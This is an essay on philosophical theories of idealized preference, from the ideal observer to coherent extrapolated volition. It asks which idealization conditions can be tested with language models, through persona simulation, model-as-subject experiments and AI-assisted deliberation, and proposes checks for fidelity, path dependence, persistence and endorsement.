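# Which idealizations of preference can be tested empirically with language models

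## What it means to idealize a preference, and what a language model can be asked to do

To idealize a preference is to ask what a person would want under better conditions, such as if they knew more, had thought for longer, or had no stake in the matter. Many philosophers hold that these hypothetical preferences, rather than people's actual ones, determine what is good for a person or what is right. The usual example comes from Bernard Williams. A man wants a gin and tonic. He thinks the bottle on the table holds gin, so he wants to mix its contents with tonic and drink the mixture, but the bottle holds petrol. His desire is real and would explain what he did next, but nobody who cared about him would help him satisfy it, and he would lose it once he learned what was in the bottle.

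Missing information can misdirect a person's preferences even when they believe nothing false. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes Dave, an unhappy loner who doesn't want a cat because he doesn't realize what good company cats are. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, adds someone who doesn't want pineapple because they have never tasted it, though they would love it, and a woman desperate to marry a high school sweetheart with whom, unknown to her, she is incompatible. What these people want differs from what would benefit them, and it is natural to describe the difference by saying what they *would* want if they knew more.

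Besides getting the cases right, this description lets a person be wrong about their own good without bringing in anyone else's standard. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, uses the name preference autonomy for the principle that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. Harsanyi also thought it absurd that we should have the same duty to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. Idealizing is meant to respect both ideas. For example, the man with the petrol is mistaken by the standard of his own wish for gin.

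Theories differ over which improvements in a person's situation or thinking, real or imagined, must come before their preference counts. Each of these improvements is an idealization condition.

### The theories and what each one asks for

Most of the theories belong to one of two families. According to a full-information account, what is good for a person is what they would want, or want for themselves, if they were fully informed and reasoning well. Sobel traces this account to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two pleasures prefers one, moral considerations aside, that pleasure contributes more to their well-being. According to an ideal observer theory, a moral claim is true if a fully informed, impartial and consistent observer would respond in the matching way.

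Roderick Firth gave the ideal observer its modern form in 1952. He argued that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly (Firth's word was "omnipercipient"). The observer also has no personal interest in the outcome, feels no passion that would bias the verdict, judges similar cases the same way, and is otherwise a normal human being. The restriction to non-moral facts keeps the definition from being circular, since it would otherwise define rightness using an observer who already had to know what is right.

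In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a person's desire as rational if it would survive or arise from a procedure he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind at the moments when it bears on the desire. Simply having the information is not enough on this account.

Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist, drew a distinction between manifest and true preferences that economists still use. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behavior shows, including any that rest on factual error, careless logic or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has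 pneumonia and asks for medication B because he wrongly thinks it is better than medication A. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi adds that the preference has to be genuine, which rules out compulsions and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable. He also points out that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that, unlike actual preferences, nobody can directly observe.

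For moral questions, as opposed to questions about one person's good, Harsanyi adds a separate condition. Someone who compares two social systems has to choose as if they had an equal chance of landing in any position in either. If there are $n$ positions with utility levels $U_1$ to $U_n$, a rational chooser then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n\right),$$

which is simply the average. Take a society with three positions. System X gives them utilities of 10, 2 and 0, and system Y gives them 5, 5 and 4. Whoever knows they will hold the top position prefers X. Whoever has a one-in-three chance of each position prefers Y, because its average is about 4.7 against 4. Harsanyi calls the choice made from the known position a personal preference and the choice made under equal chances a moral one, and holds that everybody has both kinds.

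A fully informed person may want different things from the rest of us. They would have no use for an encyclopedia, for example. To allow for this, Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) distinguishes an actual individual, A, from an idealized version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of the facts and laws of nature that bear on A's body, mind, circumstances and history. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows all this and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy the alternative, would want him to want clear liquids. On Railton's view, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and tastes, not because of the adviser's verdict,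 which follows from those facts.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) puts the whole approach into one schema, on which something is a value just in case we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He lists the questions this leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. As Sobel reports the reasoning, people who are unsure whether something would be good for them already try to imagine more fully what having it would be like. The paper comes from a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), in which Michael Smith's contribution mentions Firth's theory among related views.

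Smith explains what we have reason to do in terms of a fully rational version of ourselves. According to Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, Smith begins with requirements similar to Williams's, that the agent have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. The agent must also deliberate correctly, which for Smith includes making their desires coherent and unified, so they may lose a desire because it fits badly with the others. More recently, Smith (2025) argued in *The Ethics of Agency* that the ideal agent cannot have just any desires. An ideal agent is able to learn what the world is like and get what they want in it, robustly and over time. An agent who might happen to want to deceive or sabotage their later self would have these abilities only by luck. So the ideal agent must want to have these abilities and must want not to interfere with their exercise. Smith extends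 this argument from one's later self to other people.

John Rawls's reflective equilibrium is a method for justifying moral beliefs, not a definition of anyone's good. Unlike becoming Firth's observer, it is something a person can start doing now. Roughly, as Smith describes it, a person settles the non-moral facts of a case, notes a judgment they are confident in, and finds a general principle that supports it. They then try the principle on other cases. If it gives a verdict they can't accept, they revise either the principle or the verdict, whichever they are less sure of, and continue until nothing more needs to change. The result is a narrow equilibrium. It becomes wide when they also work through other people's principles and the reasons they give for them. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) follows the philosopher Norman Daniels in adding background theories.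 For example, psychology might show that a judgment depends on how a case was worded, which is a reason to trust it less. Only considered judgments go in at the start, meaning ones that people reach calmly, with the facts, and without haste or self-interest.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The longest list of conditions comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a machine far more capable than people should do for them, supposing somebody had solved the technical problem of making it do anything in particular. His answer starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his "volition", which is for box B, and argues that a helpful machine would attend to the volition.

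The machine then has to work out what humankind would want if people had more knowledge, could think faster, were "more the people we wished we were," and had matured further in one another's company. Fred's case with the boxes is an example of knowing more. Thinking faster covers plans that a person would see and prefer after another week on the problem. The third condition applies if Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve harms others, when his real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. The last condition is included because people form their wishes among other people, so a forecast of someone thinking alone in a padded cell would not describe any real person.

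Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to use only the desires that a person would want it to use. Such preferences about preferences also appear in later work on AI. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe the usual idealized preference as the one a person would have with rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. They note that choosing these conditions already involves a view about which of a person's preferences should take priority.

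Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how the present person would react to the result. At a short distance, they would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Two other measures describe how well defined the result is. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish becomes, and *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.

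The word "coherent" in the name refers to agreement between people. The machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky counts the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as the number of people who share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine needs more agreement to steer the world toward a specific outcome than to prevent one. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, likewise limits the machine to acting on what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common.

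### Six conditions

These theories use different vocabularies for what are often the same few improvements. Sorted by what changes in the person, they come to six.

- More information. False beliefs go and relevant true ones arrive. All of the theories ask for this in some form, although Rawls asks only for the facts of the case and Railton for very nearly everything.
- Vivid acquaintance. The person grasps what an outcome would be like, by imagining it properly or by living through it. Firth, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all include it.
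- Reflection. The person thinks for longer and with more care, in a calm state and under no pressure, and examines where their wants come from. Harsanyi's careful reasoning belongs here, and so do Yudkowsky's extra week of thought and Fred's second look at his hatred.
- Consistency. The person's wants, judgments and principles stop conflicting with one another. This is the center of Rawls's method and of Smith's coherent set of desires, and Firth requires it of the observer.
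- Impartiality. The person gives their own position no extra weight. Firth's disinterested observer and Harsanyi's equal chances both express it. Accounts of a single person's good mostly leave it out, for the plain reason that one's own good is a partial matter.
- Convergence between people. Different people, each idealized, end up wanting or judging the same.

People can have information about something without being acquainted with it, or the reverse. A smoker can recite the statistics on lung disease and have no sense of what breathlessness is like. Smith, in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, finds the same distinction in Williams's view that an agent who deliberates correctly has to know the relevant facts and also imagine fully and accurately how it would be if the desired thing came about.

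Convergence differs from the other five because it takes more than one person, and theories disagree about its role. Some predict it. Harsanyi expects people's moral preferences to coincide in theory, provided they agree about the facts of other people's utilities and how to compare them, because everyone would then be averaging the same numbers. Other theories require it. Firth defines moral claims by how any ideal observer would react, so a claim fails if two such observers would react differently. Smith, as Lillehammer describes the position, holds that there are moral reasons only if the desires of agents in reflective equilibrium converge, and not by accident. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine has no mandate without convergence. Brandt and Railton don't need convergence to say what is good for Lonnie, and Rawls's method allows two careful people to start from different judgments and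 reach different conclusions.

If a theory predicts that people's preferences will converge under better conditions, continued disagreement under those conditions is evidence against the prediction, or at least suggests that the conditions were not good enough. The same disagreement doesn't count against a theory that requires convergence, but it means the theory applies to less.

### What a language model is

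A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In the early stage of training, as Brophy describes it, the model picks up grammar, facts, patterns of reasoning, and many regularities in how people express values and biases. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers that people have written or selected. The next step is commonly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several of the model's answers to the same request and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people would rank highly.

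Both stages of training are relevant to idealized preferences. The text from the first stage contains many records of people wanting things, learning something and then wanting something else, so a model has plenty to draw on when asked how a sixty-year-old nurse would take a piece of news. The later training gives the model habits of its own, shaped by what raters liked. Those ratings are much closer to Harsanyi's manifest preferences than to his true preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to this in *Position*. They argue that people who reflect on the AI they would want ask for one that is accurate, honest and competent, and that developers should train toward those aspirations rather than the approval users give in the moment.

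A model's output depends on its input, usually called the prompt, and on some randomness in how the program picks each next word. Researchers often use three setups. A persona agent is a model instructed to answer as a described person, with an age, an occupation and perhaps a set of earlier survey answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, exchange arguments over a number of rounds and may revise their answers. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning, sometimes many pages of it, before it answers. A model's default position is the answer it gives with no persona assigned.

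### Three uses of a model

A researcher can use a language model to study idealized preferences by having it simulate a person under better conditions. The researcher describes someone to a persona agent, records the preferences it outputs for that person, supplies facts or arguments, and asks again. People do something similar when they judge how much another person would gain from something. Harsanyi writes that we imagine ourselves in their position, with their tastes, education, values and psychological make-up, and ask what we would then prefer. We do this reasonably well when we know the person and badly when we don't. The simulation's results are claims about the person simulated, so they need a human benchmark, meaning data on how real people's preferences changed under the condition in question. Fidelity is how closely the simulated change matches the real one.

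The model can also be the subject of the experiment. The researcher asks for the model's own judgment about, say, a moral dilemma, rather than its prediction of what a particular person would think. The researcher then has it reason for longer, debate with copies of itself, or resolve a contradiction, and checks whether the judgment changes. The results describe how reflection or consistency affects the value judgments of one non-human system. The practical advantage of studying a model is that a researcher can start it from the same point a thousand times and change only the order of the arguments, whereas a person can't unhear an argument. This makes it easy to test for path dependence, where the end point varies with the order, source or direction of the arguments even though the question and the starting preference are the same.

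In the remaining use, a real person deliberates with the model's help. The model supplies facts, asks for reasons, points out a conflict between two things the person has said, or describes what some outcome would be like. Researchers measure the person's preference before and after, so they can observe what the person wants when somewhat better informed instead of guessing.

Philosophers proposed this use before chatbots could do it well. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described software that would advise people on moral decisions, modelled explicitly on Firth's ideal observer. The advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, as the observer is, but it would start from the user's own principles and values and tell them what those imply in the case at hand, so two users with different values could get different advice. They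 expected it to help people move toward reflective equilibrium. In the terms used here, it is a partner in deliberation that adds information and consistency but leaves the basic values to the person.

Each condition looks different in each use. The table gives one simple version of every combination.

| Condition | Simulating a person | The model as subject | A person with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
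| More information | Give the persona agent new facts and ask again | Put the facts in the prompt | The model supplies facts and answers questions |
| Vivid acquaintance | The persona agent narrates life with the outcome, then chooses | The model describes the outcome in detail before it judges | The model describes or acts out the outcome for the person |
| Reflection | The persona agent weighs reasons before it answers | Reasoning mode, or rounds of debate | The model asks for reasons and raises counterarguments |
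| Consistency | Show the persona agent two answers that conflict | Show the model two of its own answers that conflict | The model points out a conflict in what the person has said |
| Impartiality | The persona agent chooses without knowing its social position | The model judges the same case from every party's side | The model asks the person to choose as if they could be anyone involved |
| Convergence | Compare many different persona agents before and after | Compare different models before and after | Compare many people before and after |

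Filling in a cell is easy, but it is harder to say whether the result meets the condition the cell is named for. A page of facts is far from full information, and a model's paragraph about breathlessness may or may not acquaint anyone with it. Still, people use small idealizations in ordinary life and trust them. Sobel's example is a test of which ice cream flavor someone likes best. The tester has them clear their palate between flavors, makes sure they are about equally hungry each time, and varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavor. The person's preference under these conditions is a better guide to what they like than their preference without them, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance which flavor should win.

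The question is how much of this applies beyond ice cream to the wants that philosophers care about, and which of the six conditions researchers can test with a language model, either by simulating a person's deliberation or by having people deliberate with a model. Philosophers dispute whether preferences formed under such conditions have any special authority, and an experiment alone can't settle that. An experiment can show which preferences or judgments changed, by how much, and whether the changes persist when researchers measure them again later. It can also give some evidence of whether a change came from the person's own reasons or from whoever chose the facts, wrote the prompt and trained the model. Part of that evidence is whether the person endorses the change when asked about it beforehand, afterwards, or once they have learned how it was produced.

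## Which conditions can be turned into a test: the philosophical arguments

To test an idealization condition, a researcher has to bring it about, at least in part, and record what happens to people's preferences. This requires a description of the condition without evaluative words, so that people who disagree about what is good can still agree on whether the condition holds. It also requires an intervention that produces the condition by degrees, because nobody can produce it fully, and a measurable outcome, such as a choice, a ranking or an answer on a scale. If a language model stands in for the person, the researcher also needs a human benchmark.

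Suppose a town is voting on whether to turn a car park into a playground. Anyone can check whether a resident recalls at least eight of ten listed facts about cost, noise and traffic, so a researcher can give some residents two of the facts, some five and some all ten, and count the votes in each group. Whether a resident "properly understands the issue" can't be checked in this way, because a supporter may think that nobody who properly understood it could vote no.

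Having several groups helps because preferences don't have to move steadily toward their informed state. A resident might start out indifferent, favor the playground by 3 points after learning one true fact, oppose it by 2 after learning a second, and favor it by 2 after learning all three. A study that stopped at two facts would put this resident on the wrong side, even though both facts were true.

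### Where value judgments get in

Full-information accounts usually require knowledge of the *relevant* facts, and deciding which facts are relevant can introduce a value judgment into a study unnoticed. Counting a fact as relevant whenever learning it would change the person's preference is neutral but too broad. For example, a resident might turn against the playground after learning that a neighbor they dislike is campaigning for it. If the researcher leaves that fact out because it is a bad reason, they are making a value judgment about which reasons are good.

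The meaning of "bias" is much less clear for preferences than for estimates of distance, which can err in one direction from the true figure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is drawn to this family of theories but doubts that they supply a privileged standard of value, asks what an evaluative bias could be if there is no independent truth about value to depart from. He also asks why preferences held in a calm moment should count for more than those held in a heated one. A researcher can let people calm down by asking them again the next day, but that gives no reason to prefer the second answer. Someone who pledges money to famine relief after meeting a survivor, and withdraws the pledge a day later, may have calmed down or may have stopped paying attention.

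The word "ideal" stands for whichever conditions an author approves of, so Lewis's schema has to leave them open. A researcher can replace the word with a list of operations, such as presenting ten facts, waiting a day and taking a second vote. The list still reflects a value judgment, but other people can see that judgment and repeat the experiment with a different list.

| Condition | What a researcher can set or count | Judgment that remains |
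|---|---|---|
| More information | How many listed true statements the person can recall | Which statements go on the list |
| Vivid acquaintance | Hours of direct experience, or minutes of film or description | Which experiences count as typical of the outcome |
| Reflection | Time allowed, reasons written down, days between answers | Which state of mind is the better one to choose in |
| Consistency | How many of the person's choices contradict one another | Which of the conflicting choices gives way |
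| Impartiality | The stated chance of ending up in each position | Whose positions are on the list |
| Convergence | The spread of answers before and after | Which sources of agreement are acceptable |

Anyone can check consistency by counting contradictions, but consistency doesn't determine how to resolve them. In an example of Carlsmith's, someone prefers a vacation in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the circle, and the choice of which to reverse determines whether New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles ranks first.

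Researchers can administer every condition except convergence. They can put people through one of the others and see whether their answers become more similar. They could also produce agreement directly, for instance by telling each person that everyone else already agrees, but that isn't the kind of agreement any of the theories describe.

### Why nobody can be fully informed

If the list included every fact, nobody would have to choose which ones to include. But in the 1990s, several philosophers argued that even an imaginary person with unlimited time could not have full information. Sobel (1994) concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable.

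To judge which of two lives would be better for them, the informed person has to know what each is like to live. This is difficult if, as Sobel holds, some lives can only be evaluated from the inside. L. A. Paul describes a similar problem in *Becoming a Vampire*. People facing an experience unlike any they have had before naturally want to decide by comparing what the possibilities would be like, but they lack that information.

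If the informed person lived all the available lives, one after another, each life would change them, so they wouldn't experience the next one as they would have if they had come to it fresh. Sobel's example is the first kiss. Someone who has already had many can't experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would.

Another model has the person forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author set out Sobel's objections to it. Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so someone with thousands of lives in memory may be unable to judge how any of them seemed at the time. The process might also drive them insane. We could add sanity to the conditions, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go insane.

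Sobel has two further objections that don't depend on amnesia. First, a person's outlook changes over the years, so each of us has many informed selves, whose advice may conflict. Second, an informed self who has known a far better life might decide that their ordinary self would be better off dead, much as some people might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage. That judgment would reflect the contrast between the two lives more than how good or bad the ordinary one is.

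Connie Rosati asked whether the informed self has any authority over the actual one. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she holds that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about, and an informed self may care about other things. For example, a blunt person with little empathy might freely point out their friends' faults. An adviser who fully grasps the friends' discomfort has to share some of it, and will probably recommend more tact. But this advice may give the blunt person no reason to change, just as the preferences of an imaginary chocolate-lover give a chocolate-hater no reason to order chocolate pie.

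Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. People who choose between a sympathetic life and an obtuse one are choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas people who choose peach ice cream over licorice keep the tastes they had. Normally, only a certain sort of person can appreciate each of these lives, so an adviser who fully appreciated both would have to be so changeable that they had no character of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks that Rosati hasn't proved that the adviser is impossible, only shown that trying to imagine one leads to problems.

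Don Loeb raised more practical objections. Learning enough could take lifetimes, and each new piece of information might overturn the previous verdict. If we limit the information to the science of a person's own day, what is good for them depends implausibly on when they live.

### What survives without full information

These arguments are strongest against full information as a definition of a person's good, since a definition has to give the right answer in every case. They are weaker against methods for estimating that good. crazy88 and the co-author use this distinction to defend Yudkowsky's proposal, which they take to be a way for a machine to find out, accurately enough, what someone values. One method they suggest is to simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and let some of these versions vote and trade with one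 another. No version has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia, and the voting settles conflicts between versions. They admit that no voting version could compare its life with all the others, that a random selection might give the vote to versions who are mad, and that the objection about being better off dead may still apply.

Much of Sobel's case also assumes that an informed self must never err. People constantly make rough rankings of experiences, and are often right to trust them. Most can tell that a week with the flu would be worse for them than a week by the sea without having lived through every version of either, though they would be less sure how a week by the sea compares with one in the mountains. For most purposes, a ranking is good enough if it is reliable when the difference is large, even if it is vague when the difference is small.

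Another reply is to require less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about the options. Rosati might accept an account on which it means everything the person is capable of knowing. Her own paper uses the phrase "ordinary optimal conditions" for those in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, drops the information condition entirely, so that a person's good consists in getting what they actually desire. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's objection about authority by counting the ideals that people hold for themselves as part of what motivates them. The blunt person may have an ideal of being a kinder friend, and the adviser can appeal to that.

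I suspect experimenters would lose little by dropping the requirement of full information. The condition "calm and aware of the available facts" is roughly what a well-run study can provide.

The drawback of settling for this is that somebody has to select the facts. If there are ten true facts on each side and time for only six, a person can count as "informed" after hearing six facts for the playground or six against it, so an adviser can choose the result without saying anything false.

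Rosati's question about authority can also be studied in experiments. Norlin calls it an empirical matter whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves wanted for them, but doesn't pursue the question. Researchers can study it by asking people.

### Why idealize at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealized preferences give the right answers. His objection is that philosophers who think a person's desires *make* things good for them have no reason to prefer improved desires to the ones the person has. His main example, as Sobel reports it, is a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading on your watch made it that time, every reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, if people's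 wants help to detect an independent fact about what is good for them, it makes sense to inform them before asking what they want. If their wants make things good for them, Enoch sees no reason to inform them first.

Enoch considers several defenses of idealizing. He grants that it gives more plausible results, but so would many other theories someone could devise, and a theory needs more support than that. He also grants that people try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure about it, but he thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in a real value that fuller imagination helps them see. He concedes that his objection doesn't defeat philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value. This is a large concession, since Sobel counts Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams among them.

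Sobel himself replied in 2009 that informing someone corrects their picture of the option. The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and in a sense doesn't want the one she would get. If she had an accurate picture, her desire would be for the actual marriage. That is a reason to give the informed desire more weight, and it doesn't assume any prior fact about what is good for her. The ice-cream test works this way, and its designers could run it double-blind. Sobel also thinks it unlikely that anyone chose full information to rig the results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. And he doesn't think that informed desires have to be alien to the person who lacks them. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse to ask because the resulting desires weren't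 their own.

Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintained his objection that these philosophers privilege some of our responses over others. Sobel's reply does not fully rule it out. The need for accurate understanding explains why a tester should give people true information and, where possible, a taste of what they are judging, but it doesn't obviously explain why the tester should also wait until people are calm, remove their contradictions or have them disregard their own position. Each of those conditions needs its own rationale. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles in such a theory can be.

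### What a test can check

If informed preferences track an independent truth, researchers testing an idealization condition need cases in which they already know what is good for someone. There is no agreed list of such cases for contested questions of value. Researchers might instead find out which ways of reasoning work best on questions with known answers, such as sums, and apply those to questions of value. Carlsmith discusses this suggestion and asks why standards that suit physics or mathematics should apply under a theory on which people can go wrong only by their own standards.

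If informed preferences constitute the truth, there is no independent standard to test them against. The researcher can check that the facts were true, that the person took them in and that the conversation went as planned. But the researcher can't conclude that a correctly run procedure gave the wrong answer, because on this view its answer is right by definition.

Sobel's reply makes a further test possible, because what an option would be like for someone is an ordinary fact that people can be right or wrong about. A researcher can ask people how they expect to find an option, let them try it, and compare their forecasts with their experience. If people who talked to an adviser beforehand make better forecasts than those who didn't, the adviser improved their understanding, a result that Enoch and Sobel could both accept.

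### Who chooses the procedure

Someone still has to decide how the deliberation should go, and Carlsmith argues that every way of deciding has problems. Facts about the world don't settle the question by themselves. In reflective equilibrium, for example, they don't determine how people should weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition about a case.

The natural alternative is to let people choose their own method of reflection, but they may be as torn about methods as about anything else. Asking them to choose is then like asking a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote by the best rule. They may also choose badly. Someone might approve of a method, learn that it would lead them to give up something they cherish, and reasonably count this against the method.

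It is circular to define the right procedure as the one a person would choose if they were idealized, because we would first have to know how to idealize them. This definition is also too easy to satisfy. A person who comes out of a procedure with new values has a reason to approve of it, since it led them to what they now care about. Carlsmith notes that somebody who could brainwash a person into new values could probably get them to see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

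Even an agreed procedure may not lead to one result. Carlsmith thinks the order in which someone learns facts, reads books and has experiences could change the preferences they end up with, even if they eventually got through all of them. He suggests we might tolerate a good deal of this variation. Few of anyone's possible informed selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks, so doing that could be a mistake however much those selves disagreed about everything else. In an experiment, the equivalent would be that people reach the same answer on some questions whatever the order, but not on others.

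It is also hard to tell insight from what Carlsmith calls "mind-hacking". He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can predict that reading it would leave them, too, thinking they had seen something true, and can still regard it as a kind of brainwashing and refuse to read it. Asking people whether the novel gives insight won't settle the question, whether or not they have read it.

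Carlsmith considers the criterion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator can convince people of anything, their belief in a particular claim is poor evidence for it. Researchers can test this directly by having the same adviser argue for the opposite conclusion to a comparable group.

The criterion has limits in both directions. People grow attached to the town they were raised in, and would have grown attached to a different one had they grown up there, yet few of them consider this manipulation. The novel passes the test because it works only through its particular content. Both sides of a question also often have good arguments. If one adviser gives one group three sound considerations for a policy, and another gives a second group three against it, both may move people without any trickery. It follows only that at least one group hasn't reached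 the preference it would have after hearing all six.

### Four checks

These arguments lead to four checks on any experiment that is supposed to show what people would want under better conditions.

Fidelity applies when a model simulates the people. Simulated selves can vote on someone's behalf only if they change their minds as that person would. A simulation could reproduce a town's present opinions perfectly and still be wrong about how the ten facts would change them. But high fidelity doesn't make the result an ideal, because a faithful simulation of easily led people will be easily led too.

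The check for path dependence addresses Carlsmith's worry about multiple end points and the problem of selected facts. When the test uses an adviser, one direct way to run this check is to change which side the adviser favors.

Sobel's objection about informed selves at different times is a reason to check whether a preference persists, since one that lasts only as long as the conversation reflects just one of those selves. But a preference can fade because the person reconsidered it or because they forgot the facts, so the researcher should also test their memory. Persistence also doesn't show that a change was an improvement, because the effects of brainwashing might last for years.

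The value of a person's endorsement as evidence depends on when they give it. Before the procedure, people can say whether they would trust it, though they may be mistaken about it. Approval given afterwards is weak evidence, for the reason Carlsmith gives. Researchers can learn more by telling people how the change came about, for example that the adviser had instructions to promote the playground and left out four facts, and then asking whether they stand by the change. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a reason to care about what people can learn in this way. He argues that my informed self could reasonably want me to want something only if I could rationally acquire that desire, which depends on what my informed self could reliably convey to me.

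### A worked example

In an invented example, two groups of a hundred people each start out split 50/50 between policy X and policy Y. After the first group talks with adviser A, 70 favor X and 30 favor Y. After the second group talks with adviser B, those numbers are reversed. The first result alone would look like a finding that informed people prefer X.

Now suppose that both groups had ended at 65/35 instead. If $s$ is the percentage who favor X at the start, and $a$ and $b$ are the percentages after each adviser, we can separate two quantities:

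$$\text{average shift} = \frac{a+b}{2} - s, \qquad \text{gap between advisers} = a - b.$$

| Case | Start | After adviser A | After adviser B | Average shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite results | 50 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Same result | 50 | 65 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| Some of each | 50 | 75 | 55 | 15 | 20 |

People moved further when the two advisers produced opposite results, but the average shift was zero, and where a group ended up depended entirely on its adviser. The smaller movement when both advisers produced the same result is more informative, because it didn't depend on the adviser. Actual studies may well look like the last row, with some movement that both advisers share and some that depends on the adviser.

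This is why a shift alone shows nothing about what people would want under better conditions. A study with only adviser A would find a 20-point shift in the first case whether the adviser had explained the policies well, charmed people, given them half the facts, or made them feel that X was the polite answer.

The 65/35 result is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Both advisers may have left out the same fact, especially if they run on the same language model. The result would be more convincing if the advisers had different developers or were told to favor opposite sides. The two groups could also match by chance. With a hundred people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 13 percentage points, so an observed gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 10. Equal totals can also hide differences between individuals, since the people adviser A persuaded may not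 be the people adviser B would have persuaded.

The researcher would then ask both groups again after a few months and tell them how the advisers worked. If the 65 had fallen to 52 while people still remembered the facts, there would be little reason to treat 65 as their informed view. There would be more reason to do so if most of those who switched stood by X after learning what each adviser had left out.

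Finally, suppose the researcher runs the first case with persona agents, and the agents end at 65/35 with both advisers. This looks more like the result of good deliberation than the real people's split does. But it fails as a prediction about those people, because they ended at 70/30 with one adviser and 30/70 with the other.

### Whether there is a preference to find

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden dispute the assumption that people have an informed preference and the difficulty is getting to it. They use the term "preference purification" for the attempt to remove the errors from people's choices and recover the true preferences underneath. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think the inner agent exists. A cafeteria customer might choose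 cake when the cake is displayed first and fruit when the fruit is, without reasoning badly or missing any facts. Maybe he just wants cake more when he sees it first, and then there is no answer to which one he really prefers.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers this objection and four others, and distinguishes the claims that informed preferences exist, that they can be reconstructed, and that they matter for welfare. Experiments bear mostly on the first two. A defender can also deny that the preference must already be inside the person. An informed preference could be a fact about how someone would respond to accurate information, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. This requires that the person would respond in only one way. If they would choose X after one fair and complete conversation and Y after another, they have no single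 informed preference, and the path dependence is a fact about them rather than a measurement error.

A similar doubt applies to agreement between people. Joel Leibo and colleagues, writing in 2025 about aligning AI systems, reject the assumption that rational people would converge on one set of moral views if they talked for long enough under good conditions. They treat moral disagreement as normal and lasting, rather than as mainly misunderstanding, and look to conventions and institutions that let people who disagree live together.

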